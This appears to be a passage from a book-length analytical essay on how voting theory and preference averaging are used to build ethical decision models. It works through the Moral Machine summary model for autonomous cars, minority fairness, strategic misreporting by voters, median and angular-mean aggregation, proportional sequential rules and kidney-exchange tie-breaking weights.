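Suppose there are only two voters, Anna and Ben. Anna's weights are −1 for each person who dies and −0.5 for each dog, and Ben's are −2 and 0. The summary model averages them, so its weights are −1.5 and −0.25. A car must kill either two people, or one person and three dogs.

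| Who dies | Anna's score | Ben's score | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| One person and three dogs | −2.5 | −2 | −2.25 |

The car kills the person and the dogs. Anna narrowly prefers the other outcome, but each summary score is the average of her score and Ben's, and Ben's preference prevails because his scores are further apart. When scores are weighted sums, the summary score always equals the average of the voters' scores, so averaging the weights once in advance gives the same result as asking every voter for a score during the emergency.

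Noothigattu and colleagues average the models for speed. They argue that a car with a split second to decide can't combine information from millions of voters. With the summary model, the car only has to store 23 numbers.

Ideally, the summary model would predict the same share of voters for each possible ranking as all the voter models do together. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute the weights that come closest to this, because the shares have no explicit formula. They instead matched utilities, which they describe as a proxy.

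They prove that the plain average is the best choice by this substitute standard. For any outcome *x*, a voter's utility follows a bell curve with mean β_i·*x* and variance ½. The average of all *N* utilities also follows a bell curve, with mean β̄·*x* and variance 1/(2*N*). The summary model has to use a curve with variance ½, so they can choose only its centre, β·*x*. They compare the two curves using KL divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Here it equals a constant plus (β̄·*x* − β·*x*)², which is smallest when β is the average β̄.

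This proposition shows where to centre a single curve of fixed width, but not that the curve fits well. The constant is ½ ln *N* + 1/(2*N*) − ½, which grows with the number of voters because the average utility of a million people hardly varies, while the summary model keeps the noise of one person. The proposition also implies nothing about vote shares. Three voters with mean utilities of 1, 1 and 1 for an outcome have the same average as three with 6, 0 and −3, so the summary model scores the outcome the same in both cases, although only the first three agree.

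### Why the authors call it voting

When the car has to choose, its software multiplies the features of each available outcome by the summary weights, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest total. Noothigattu and colleagues describe this as voting, although the software counts no ballots, because the summary model gives a probability to every possible ranking of the outcomes and they treat these probabilities as shares of voters. If *x* scores 1 point more than *z*, the model gives an 84 percent probability that *x* is preferred to *z*, which they interpret as 84 percent of voters preferring *x*. The shares for all the rankings together form a preference profile, and a voting rule can then select a winner from it.

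In one person's model, the noise represents the modellers' uncertainty about what she prefers, but in the summary model it represents differences between people. Its size doesn't depend on how much those people differ, because the designers fixed the variance at ½ beforehand. The profile would be the same whether all 1.3 million visitors had identical weights or very different weights with the same average.

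Noothigattu and colleagues' main theorem makes it unnecessary to count the votes of this imagined electorate. The count could otherwise be slow, because ten outcomes have 3,628,800 possible rankings and even the probability of a single ranking can be hard to compute.

### Why every reasonable rule picks the same outcome

The theorem relies on three definitions:

- An outcome *a* **swap-dominates** an outcome *b* if every ranking that places *a* above *b* has at least as large a share of the voters as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged.
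- A voting rule is **monotonic** if moving a winner up in some voters' rankings never makes it lose, and never turns a losing outcome into a winner.
- A voting rule is **neutral** if it treats all outcomes alike, so that exchanging two outcomes on every ballot also exchanges them in the result.

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five groups of voters.

| Share of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
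|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 35% | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 10% | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 10% | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 10% | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Here *a* swap-dominates *b*. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* has the same share as *b*, *a*, *c*, and *a*, *c*, *b* has the same share as *b*, *c*, *a*. The ranking *c*, *a*, *b* has a 10 percent share, while nobody holds *c*, *b*, *a*. Swap-dominance is a demanding condition. In the earlier example of nine voters and three ways to allocate a kidney, neither *a* nor *b* swap-dominates the other, and plurality and the Borda count choose different winners.

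Most familiar voting rules, including plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, are monotonic and neutral. A rule that kept the car on course unless two thirds of voters wanted it to swerve would not be neutral. The voter models also have no feature for swerving, so the system can't treat killing someone by swerving as worse than killing someone by staying on course.

The theorem states that if a profile comes from a Thurstone–Mosteller model, every monotonic and neutral rule that ignores who cast which ballot accepts the outcome with the highest mean utility. "Accepts" means that the outcome wins or ties for first place. The same is true of the Plackett–Luce model, which uses a slightly different noise curve. The proof has four steps:

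1. Suppose *a* has a mean utility of 1 and *b* has a mean utility of 0, and the two random draws turn out to be 2 and 0. It is about 55 times as likely that *a* drew the 2 as that *b* did. For draws *u*₁ and *u*₂ and mean utilities μ_a and μ_b, the ratio is e raised to the power 2(*u*₁ − *u*₂)(μ_a − μ_b). It is never below 1 if *u*₁ is at least *u*₂ and μ_a is at least μ_b.
2. Every ranking with *a* above *b* comes from draws in which *a* did better. Exchanging those two draws produces the ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged, which by step 1 can't be more likely. So *a* swap-dominates *b*, whatever other outcomes are available.
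3. Suppose a monotonic and neutral rule accepts *b* and rejects *a*. For each ranking with *a* above *b*, take the voters by whom it outnumbers its exchanged version. On their ballots, move *b* up to just below *a*, and then move *a* down to where *b* was. Because the rule is monotonic, *a* still loses after both moves. But the profile is now the original one with *a* and *b* exchanged, so a neutral rule must accept *a*. This is a contradiction, so any such rule that accepts *b* also accepts *a*.
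4. The outcome with the highest mean utility swap-dominates all the others. A rule that rejected it would have to reject every other outcome too, but a voting rule must return at least one winner.

The guarantee is weak for some rules, since a rule that declares every outcome a winner is also monotonic and neutral. For the Borda count and Copeland's rule, Noothigattu and colleagues prove the stronger result that the winners are exactly the outcomes with the highest score. Picking the outcome with the highest score therefore gives the same result as a full Borda count of the imagined electorate.

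Arrow's theorem does not apply here, because it concerns procedures that accept any combination of rankings, and the summary model can produce only some combinations. In those combinations, the majority always prefers the alternative with the higher score, so majority preferences never form a cycle.

In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extended the result to more voting rules and more kinds of noise. They used two weaker forms of dominance. An outcome majority-dominates another if at least as many voters prefer it as prefer the other. It position-dominates another if it has at least as many first places, at least as many first and second places combined, and so on down the ballot. They argue that an outcome is justified when these two relations and swap-dominance all select it.

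An example the paper takes from earlier work shows that majority preference and position-dominance can conflict. Of 11 voters, four rank the outcomes *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, three rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. A majority of six to five prefers *a* to *b*, and *a* also beats *c*, so Copeland's rule selects *a*. But *b* position-dominates *a*, with five first places against four and nine places in the top two against eight, and it wins the Borda count by 14 points to 12. The two relations always agree in a profile generated by a single list of scores, so their agreement there follows from the model and isn't independent evidence that the outcome is right.

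### When options disappear

A car may have five possible paths at one moment and three a moment later. If the best path is still available, the car should presumably still choose it. Noothigattu and colleagues call this property stability. When some outcomes are removed but at least one previous winner remains, a stable method selects exactly the previous winners that remain.

The Borda count isn't stable in general. In Noothigattu and colleagues' example, half the voters rank five outcomes *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*, and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. The table shows the points from one ballot of each kind, before and after *u* and *v* drop out.

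| Available outcomes | *x* | *y* | *u* | *w* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only *x*, *y* and *w* | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | – |

With all five outcomes, *x* wins, but without *u* and *v*, *y* wins, although no voter has changed their mind. The first half of the voters placed *u* and *v* between *x* and *y*, which increased the lead their ballots gave *x*. Copeland's rule picks the same winner in both cases on these ballots.

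Noothigattu and colleagues prove that both rules are stable when the profile comes from the summary model. The winner is then the outcome with the highest score, and an outcome's score doesn't depend on what else is available.

Fioravanti and colleagues describe stability more broadly, as a way to ensure similar decisions in similar situations. In their example, a car with no pedestrians ahead should make the same choice with three passengers as with two. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because adding a passenger changes an outcome's features, and a small change in features can reverse the order of two outcomes with close scores.

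### How well the summary matches the voter models

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often the summary model picks the same winner as a Borda count of all the voter models. For the Borda count, they gave every voter model equal weight and combined the models' predicted rankings into one profile.

The first test used simulated voters and gave the system each voter's true weights, so only the averaging could cause errors. In the main simulation, agreement rose with the number of voters and reached 93.9 percent. It reached 96.2 percent with three alternatives instead of five, and 94.7 percent with 20 features instead of 10.

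This was a fairly easy test for averaging. The simulated voters' weights followed a bell curve around a common centre, so the average voter was also a typical one. There were no opposing camps, and no small group had much larger weights than everyone else. With two alternatives and a very large number of such voters, averaging and majority voting would always give the same result.

The test on Moral Machine data is more informative because the researchers didn't choose how opinions were distributed. Consulting all 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they estimated the combined profile by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing a ranking from that voter's model. Over 3,000 test cases, the summary model agreed with the Borda count 98.2 percent of the time with two alternatives and 95.1 percent with ten. Random choice would agree 50 percent and 10 percent of the time, respectively.

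Both sides of this comparison use the same fitted voter models. If 14 answers were too few to capture a visitor's views, the errors affect both the summary model and the Borda count, so the two can still agree. The researchers had no real votes to compare with, and they didn't measure the choices against any moral standard. The 98.2 percent therefore shows only that averaging changed few of the voter models' results.

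The figure also doesn't show which cases changed. With two alternatives, the methods disagreed about once in 55 cases. Some disagreements may be sampling errors in close votes, but in others averaging may have overruled a clear majority.

### Where averaging and voting part

Averaging can overrule a majority even with three voters and two outcomes. If two voters score *x* one point above *z* and the third scores *x* four points below *z*, then *z* has the higher average even though two of the three voters prefer *x*.

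| | Score of *x* minus score of *z* | Chance of preferring *x* |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | +1 | 84% |
| Second voter | +1 | 84% |
| Third voter | −4 | Almost 0% |
| Average of the three | −0.67 | 56% |

If each voter model votes separately, *x* receives about 56 percent of the expected vote and wins. But the average score difference is −0.67, so the summary model chooses *z* and predicts that about 25 percent of its imagined electorate prefers *x*.

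The theorem still holds in this example, because every monotonic and neutral rule would choose *z* from the summary model's profile. But that profile no longer represents the three voters. The choice of voting rule stops mattering only after averaging has removed their disagreement, and averaging can itself reverse the result.

Averaging gives more influence to voters with larger weights. If the third voter's difference were −1.9 instead of −4, the average would be slightly positive and *x* would win. Under voting, the change from −1.9 to −4 hardly matters, since the third voter is almost certain to choose *z* either way.

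A utilitarian might prefer averaging for this reason. If the third voter cares about the outcome four times as much as each of the others, perhaps her preference should prevail. But the size of a voter's weights is a poor measure of how much she cares, because it also depends on how consistently she chooses and on when the fitting software stopped.

Noothigattu and colleagues object to a similar step in a kidney exchange system by Freedman and colleagues, which uses the probabilities of people's choices to set how much each type of patient counts. They point out that a 0.9 probability of people choosing a young patient over an old one doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. Their own system also derives amounts from choice probabilities when it fits weights to people's choices and then averages the weights across people. The high agreement on Moral Machine data suggests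 that this seldom changed the winner there, but it doesn't justify comparing weights between people.

Giving every voter's weights the same overall size would remove part of the problem. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, a study of how averaging treats majority and minority groups, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) assume that each voter's list of weights has length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Even so, they call averaging preferences "qualitatively different" from averaging votes on outcomes.

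The three-voter example shows why equal lengths aren't enough. Suppose the first two voters each have weights of 0.28 and 0.96 on two features, and the third has weights of −1 and 0, so that every list of weights has length 1. If *x* exceeds *z* by 4 units on the first feature and equals it on the second, the voters' scores for *x* minus their scores for *z* are +1.12, +1.12 and −4. The average is −0.59, so the summary model chooses *z*, although *x* would receive 58 percent of the modelled vote. The third voter prevails because she cares only about the feature on which the outcomes differ.

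If every voter model scores *x* above *z*, the averaged model does too, because the average of positive differences is positive. Some other methods that produce a single model lack this guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human feedback. It considers methods that combine the rankings of many voters, each with their own weights, into a ranking that also comes from one list of weights. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), researchers have proved that even an optimally trained linear reward model can score *b* above *a* when everyone prefers *a*. Fitting a separate model to each voter before averaging avoids this, provided the voter models are accurate.

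### Several models instead of one

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models could be more accurate than a single average. Each model would represent a share of the voters. In the example with differences of +1, +1 and −4, one model could represent the first two voters, with a share of two thirds, and another the third voter. Together the two models would reproduce the 56 percent vote for *x*. The researchers leave open how to find a good mixture, how to aggregate its preferences and how much computing time this would take.

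Their theorem wouldn't apply to a mixture, so the choice of voting rule would matter again. For example, three models with very little noise could represent the three groups in the nine-voter kidney example, with shares of four ninths, three ninths and two ninths. Plurality would again select *a*, and the Borda count would select *b*.

Computing time may be less of a problem than feared. An outcome's Borda score is the expected number of outcomes a voter ranks below it, so a computer can find it by adding the probabilities that a voter prefers it to each of the others, without listing millions of rankings. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a mixture of ten models requires only 450 probabilities.

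The same shortcut weakens the original argument for averaging. Each model has 23 weights, so comparing two outcomes under all 1.3 million voter models takes about 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a small fraction of a second. A single model still has the advantage that people can inspect its 23 weights before putting it in a car.

Later work on language models studies how many models a mixture needs. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a small set of weighted scoring functions whose split on each pair of answers matches the split among people. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer, functions with 60 percent of the total weight should score it higher. They prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many people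 there are.

Opinion polls work for a similar reason. If a share *p* of all voters prefers *x*, the share in a random sample of *k* voters has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). For a sample of 25, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, so the typical error is no more than 10 percentage points. Finding a set with no error is NP-hard, even when the exact shares are known for every pair. Halpern and colleagues' method can also present a user with several answers that reflect different views, but a car has to choose one outcome.

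When there are only a few voters and no emergency, designers can keep a separate model for each voter. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this to distribute donated food. Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one, but here they warn that reducing all the voters to one model may cause a "significant loss to accuracy". Because the system preserves the voters' disagreements, its designers needed a voting rule. They chose the Borda count because errors in the predicted votes are less likely to change its results.

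## Minorities and strategic answers

A fleet of cars that shares one averaged model will use it in many crashes, so a group that loses one dispute may lose most of the others too. To study this, Feffer and colleagues divided the population into a majority and a minority and assumed that everyone within a group has the same preferences. They then calculated how many disputes between the groups the minority would win, both when everyone answers honestly and when each group reports whatever suits it best.

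### Disagreement as an angle

With two features, we can draw a voter's weights as an arrow, where one weight is its horizontal extent and the other its vertical extent. Feffer and colleagues call this arrow a preference vector. All their vectors have length 1, so voters differ only in which way their arrows point.

Subtracting the features of the second outcome from those of the first gives a difference that can be drawn as another arrow. The voter prefers the first outcome if this arrow points less than 90 degrees away from her preference vector, so each outcome is favoured by half of all possible preference directions.

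If the preference vector turns by 60 degrees, the boundary between the two halves turns with it, and the preference reverses for difference arrows in two opposite wedges, each 60 degrees wide. Together they cover 120 of the 360 degrees, or one third. So if all directions are equally likely, two voters whose vectors are 60 degrees apart disagree about one comparison in three. In general, the share of comparisons they disagree about is the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees, which is half at 90 degrees and all of them at 180.

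### The minority's share when everyone is honest

Suppose the minority is 30 percent of the population. The average is 0.7 times the majority's vector plus 0.3 times the minority's, and it points somewhere between the two. If α is the minority's share of the population and φ is the angle between the groups, the average lies at an angle *t* from the majority's vector, where

tan *t* = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

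The averaged model's choice differs from the majority's in *t*/180 of comparisons, and in all of these it matches the minority's. The two groups disagree in φ/180 of comparisons, so the minority wins *t*/φ of the disputes. For example, when φ is 90 degrees, tan *t* is 0.3/0.7, so *t* is 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26 percent, of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Comparisons in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes the minority wins |
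|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. When the two groups' vectors are 150 degrees apart, the minority's vector points mostly in the opposite direction to the majority's, so it mostly shortens the average vector rather than turning it. Only turning the average can change the ranking. If the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions, the average points the same way as the majority's, and the minority has no effect on the ranking.

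These shares are all below 30 percent, but if people voted separately on each pair of outcomes, the minority would lose every dispute at any angle. Honest averaging is therefore unfair to the minority only if 30 percent of the people should win 30 percent of the disputes, a moral claim that supporters of majority rule would reject.

### When groups misreport their preferences

Suppose the groups are 90 degrees apart and the minority is honest. The majority can cancel the minority's influence by reporting a vector 25.4 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority. The majority's sideways pull is then 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, equal to the minority's, so the average points in the majority's true direction. The majority can cancel the minority's pull whatever the minority reports, because that pull is at most 0.3 and the majority's can be as large as 0.7.

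An equilibrium is a pair of reports in which neither group could do better by changing its own. If the average differed from the majority's true vector, the majority would change its report. So in any equilibrium the average equals the majority's true vector, and the majority wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues also find the reports that produce this result. The minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, even if the two groups' true vectors are only 60 degrees apart. When the minority is 30 percent of voters, the majority reports a vector 25.4 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority. The minority can turn the average at most 25.4 degrees from the majority's report (the sine of this angle is 0.3/0.7), so it can bring the average back to the majority's true vector but no closer to its own.

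Such an equilibrium exists only if the true vectors are less than 180 − 25.4 = 154.6 degrees apart. If they are 160 degrees apart, the minority would do better to pull the average the other way round the circle, leaving it 50.8 degrees beyond the majority's true view but only 149.2 degrees from the minority's. The majority would then change its report, the minority would respond, and no pair of fixed reports would be stable. The limit is lower when the groups are closer in size, falling to about 125 degrees for a minority of 45 percent.

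### From two groups to a million respondents

The restriction to two dimensions matters less than it seems, because Feffer and colleagues prove that even with many features, any equilibrium between two groups lies in the plane that contains their true vectors. The assumption that all directions of difference are equally likely is stronger. If two groups differ only in how they value dogs, and few crashes involve dogs, they will seldom disagree, however large the angle between their vectors.

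Real populations also don't consist of two uniform groups. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) compared 137 preference vectors based on Moral Machine data and found an average angle of 21 degrees between them and a maximum of 54. At 21 degrees, an honest minority of 30 percent would win 29.8 percent of disputes under averaging, which is almost its proportional share. Individuals may be further apart if each of the 137 vectors combines many people's answers.

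Feffer and colleagues argue informally that groups could misreport their preferences without organising, because each person only has to know the sizes of the groups and which way the average leans. As long as the average falls short of the majority's view, every member of the majority gains by exaggerating, and they outnumber the minority. But one person among 1.3 million would gain almost nothing, and few visitors to a website could know where the average lies. An organised campaign is a more realistic danger, especially if people knew that real cars would follow the result.

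The visitors also couldn't submit a vector directly, so anyone who wanted to mislead the software would have to answer the pairwise questions as a person with different weights would. A visitor might also gain extra influence by answering with unusual consistency. The model of Feffer and colleagues rules this out because all its vectors have the same length.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed dishonest answers to the pairwise questions that AI systems use to learn several people's preferences. Like Noothigattu and colleagues, they assumed that each person scores outcomes by a weighted sum of features. They proved that, in the worst case, one person can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method that tries to maximise average satisfaction by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.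 Pairwise questions therefore don't prevent manipulation, but this constructed case doesn't show how vulnerable a large survey would be.

### Medians

An average is easy to manipulate because any change in a voter's reported weight moves it. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle weight for each feature separately, is harder to move. A voter whose weight for children is above the median can't raise the median by reporting an even higher weight, and reporting one below the median can only move it away from her own view.

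With two uniform groups, however, the middle weight for every feature is the majority's. The majority therefore wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues suggest this may make this median worse than averaging. The median can also discard views that everyone shares. If three voters each give a weight of 1 to a different feature and 0 to the other two, the median is 0 for all three features. An outcome that is better on every feature then scores the same as one that is worse on every feature.

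Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof, meaning that no individual can gain by misreporting, although a group acting together can. The proof comes from research on where to place a shared facility, where each person wants the result to be as close as possible to her own position. A machine that ranks outcomes uses only the direction of the result, and this can make lying worthwhile. Consider three voters and two features:

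| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| David | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Eva | 0.10 | −0.99 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Clara wants the weights to be in the ratio 3 to 4, but the median weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. If she reports 0.15 and 0.99 instead, the median weights become 0.15 and 0.20. These are in the ratio she wants, so the machine ranks every pair of outcomes as she does.

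Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted the coordinate-wise median to weights learned from comparisons. Their method estimates each person's weights with a margin of error, takes medians, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable median within those margins. A person's possible gain from lying is then roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of answers per person. For the Moral Machine, with 23 features and 14 answers, this factor is about 1.3, and reducing it to 0.3 would take over 200 answers per person. The proof also assumes that the features can vary independently, but they cannot in Noothigattu and colleagues' model because it includes a redundant total.

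Without such assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method for *k* people can produce as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either always follow the same person's preferences, which everyone else may oppose, or always choose between the same two options, which may both be terrible.

The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the voters' vectors. If 70 percent of voters share a vector, the geometric median is that vector, because moving away from it adds more distance for the 70 percent than it can remove for the others, so an honest minority again has no effect on the result. According to Feffer and colleagues, El-Mhamdi and others have shown that this median isn't strategyproof in general.

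### Medians of tradeoffs

Designers could ask people directly for tradeoffs, such as how many dogs' deaths are as bad as one person's, instead of taking medians of weights. If five people answer 5, 10, 20, 50 and 1,000, the mean is 217 and the median is 20. The person who answered 1,000 could double the mean by answering a little over 2,000, but she can't raise the median.

The medians of several tradeoffs may contradict one another, though. Suppose three people give these answers:

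| | Dogs per person | Cats per dog | Cats per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Second answer | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Third answer | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Median | 20 | 2 | 80 |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the medians are not, because 20 × 2 is 40 and the third median is 80. A machine that used all three medians would have no single value for a cat's life.

Conitzer and co-authors have studied how to combine such judgments. According to Feffer and colleagues, *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015) discusses the general difficulties of doing so, and *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (2016) and *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (2019) propose median-based procedures that resist strategic voting. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* also warns that participation needs context and a local setting, which a worldwide survey lacks, and that no method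 of combining answers can make up for badly chosen features.

### A randomly chosen voter

Another approach is to draw one voter at random and do what she prefers. If the system draws a new voter for each crash, a minority of 30 percent wins 30 percent of disputes on average, however much the groups' preferences differ. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answers matter only if the system draws her, and it then follows them exactly.

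Feffer and colleagues report that economists have nevertheless found this method unattractive. Allan Gibbard objected that it leaves "too much to chance", and Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should decide major social questions. Conitzer and colleagues noted in 2015 that people may trust a colleague's judgment more than that of a random member of the public. With 1.3 million voters, the draw will sometimes pick a person who clicked at random or who always saves the dog. Drawing one voter for the whole fleet would be worse, because that person's view would decide what every car does in a crash.

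### An average of angles

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean as a single, fixed set of weights that treats minorities proportionally. It is the direction with the smallest average squared angle to the voters' vectors. With a minority of 30 percent, the angular mean lies 30 percent of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's. If the groups are 150 degrees apart, it is 45 degrees from the majority, compared with 18.8 for the ordinary average. The minority then wins 45/150, or 30 percent, of the disputes.

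Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, a group with identical vectors that makes up a fraction α of the population will agree with the angular mean on at least a fraction α of comparisons. Like the analysis of two groups, the proof assumes that all directions of difference are equally likely. The guarantee counts comparisons on which everyone agrees, so it is easier to meet than one that promises the same share of disputed comparisons. With two groups 90 degrees apart, a minority of 30 percent already agrees with the ordinary average on 63 percent of comparisons. Its agreement falls below 30 percent only when the groups are more than about 146 degrees apart.

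The choice of method hardly mattered for the original Moral Machine vectors. The angular mean and the ordinary average were 0.03 degrees apart, and even the worst-off voter agreed with the result on about 81 percent of comparisons. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features from each dataset that made the angles between voters vary the most. The table shows the worst-off voter's agreement as a multiple of the guaranteed share, so a value below 1 means that the voter got less than that share.

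| Method | Moral Machine | Kidney allocation | Food donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Angular mean | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Borda count | 4.5 | 11 | 1.7 |

Only the angular mean and the Borda count passed in all three cases. When the researchers selected small samples of sharply divided voters, the Borda count often failed too.

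The guarantee is very weak in a large population where no two people have the same vector. One voter among 137 is guaranteed agreement on only 0.7 percent of comparisons, and one among a million on almost none. Baharav and colleagues also take the vectors as given, but a group can gain by misreporting its vector. If the groups are 90 degrees apart and the minority is honest, a majority that reports a vector 38.6 degrees past its true one, away from the minority's, makes the angular mean equal its true vector.

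### Sharing out a series of decisions

A system can also be proportional by keeping track of who has won before. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study three rules for a series of decisions in which each voter approves one or more of the available options. Suppose there are ten decisions and ten voters, seven of whom always want to protect the passengers and three the pedestrians. Choosing the most popular option each time would give the seven every decision. All three rules give them seven decisions and the other voters three, but they do so in different ways:

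- **Sequential Phragmén** treats each decision as a load of 1 that its supporters share, and picks the option that keeps the highest load as low as possible. The seven would carry 1/7 each after one win and 2/7 after two, both less than the 1/3 that the other three would carry after one. The seven therefore win the first two decisions. A third win would bring them to 3/7, so the three win the next one.
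- **The Method of Equal Shares** gives each voter an equal budget, here 1 unit, and each decision costs the number of voters divided by the number of decisions, here also 1 unit. The seven can split the cost more ways, so they buy the first seven decisions and run out of money. The three buy the rest.
- **Proportional Approval Voting** counts a voter's first approved decision as worth 1, her second as 1/2, her third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the series with the highest total. A third win for the three adds 3 × 1/3 = 1, while an eighth win for the seven would add only 7/8.

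Chandak and colleagues prove that under each rule, if a group of 30 percent of voters agrees on an option in every round, at least 30 percent of the decisions, rounded down, will each be approved by at least one member of the group. Different members may approve different decisions, so each member could still approve less than 30 percent. Equal Shares and Proportional Approval Voting guarantee that at least one member approves that share, but Sequential Phragmén doesn't. In one example of Sequential Phragmén, six out of ten voters all approve the same option in each of ten rounds, yet each of them approves only five of the decisions.

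Only Sequential Phragmén would suit cars, because Equal Shares requires the number of decisions in advance and Proportional Approval Voting requires every decision in advance. The cars would have to share a record of past crashes, and two identical crashes could end differently because of earlier ones. If a pedestrian died because the voters who favour pedestrians had won last time, the family could reasonably object. This is less troubling for decisions such as who receives donated food, since someone who misses out today can receive some tomorrow.

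Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine data. They fitted a model to each of 197 countries and treated the countries as voters. They also trained a combined model on 100 answers from each country. In each of 100 test rounds, every country approved the one alternative out of 100 that its model ranked highest. The combined model made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84 percent of rounds. The three rules, and two older ones with similar aims, distributed approved decisions more equally among countries and gave more of them to the countries that did badly.

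Training one model on equal numbers of answers from every country therefore didn't produce a proportional compromise. But the researchers had generated alternatives on which the countries disagreed, because the countries usually had very similar preferences among ordinary random alternatives. A car also rarely has 100 options. Like the comparison of angles, the test indicates that the method of aggregation matters mainly when voters are deeply divided.

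None of the three rules is strategyproof, and Chandak and colleagues point out that earlier results show no proportional method can be. Under Sequential Phragmén, one of the seven voters could withhold her approval in the first round. The other six would still win, with loads of 1/6 each, and she would keep a load of 0 and have more influence later. This would be harder with a fitted model, because she would have to give misleading survey answers before knowing which decisions were coming.

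## Uses in kidney exchange, food donation and language models

Researchers have applied these methods to allocating kidneys and donated food. Preference training, the main way of shaping how language models answer, also combines many people's comparisons. The three uses differ in whom the designers ask, what kind of model they fit to people's answers, and what the result controls.

| | Kidney exchange | Food donation | Language models |
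|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Online workers | People involved with one charity | A sample of evaluators |
| What the designers fit | One set of weights | One model per person | One reward model |
| How the answers combine | In a single fit to all of them | In a Borda count of predicted rankings | In a single fit to all of them |
| What the result does | Breaks ties between plans | Recommends who gets a donation | Scores answers during training |

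### Breaking ties between transplant plans

Kidney exchange software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and often several sets help the same number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Ordinary software picks whichever solution it happens to find. The American national exchange also gives some matches priority, using weights that a committee sets.

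In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020, with an earlier version presented in 2018), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues instead took the weights from members of the public. They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. The workers mentioned age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for unrelated health problems. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5. The question had given age as an example, which probably increased its lead.

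The researchers gave each of the top three characteristics two possible values, which makes eight types of patient. Another 289 workers each compared all 28 pairs of types and chose who should get the only kidney. The researchers turned these 8,092 answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type *i* a positive score *p*ᵢ and sets the chance that a respondent prefers *i* to *j* at *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). In the table, before their diagnosis, light drinkers had one drink a month and heavy drinkers had five a day, and the cancer is skin cancer in remission.

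| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

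The software first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then picks the plan with the highest total patient weight among those that reach this number.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the weights and 20 times without. About 62 percent of patients found a match either way. This share was roughly the same for every type of patient without the weights, but with them, patients of the top type found a match nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom type. The weights affected almost only pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, since other patients usually found a match anyway.

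### Nine times as valuable?

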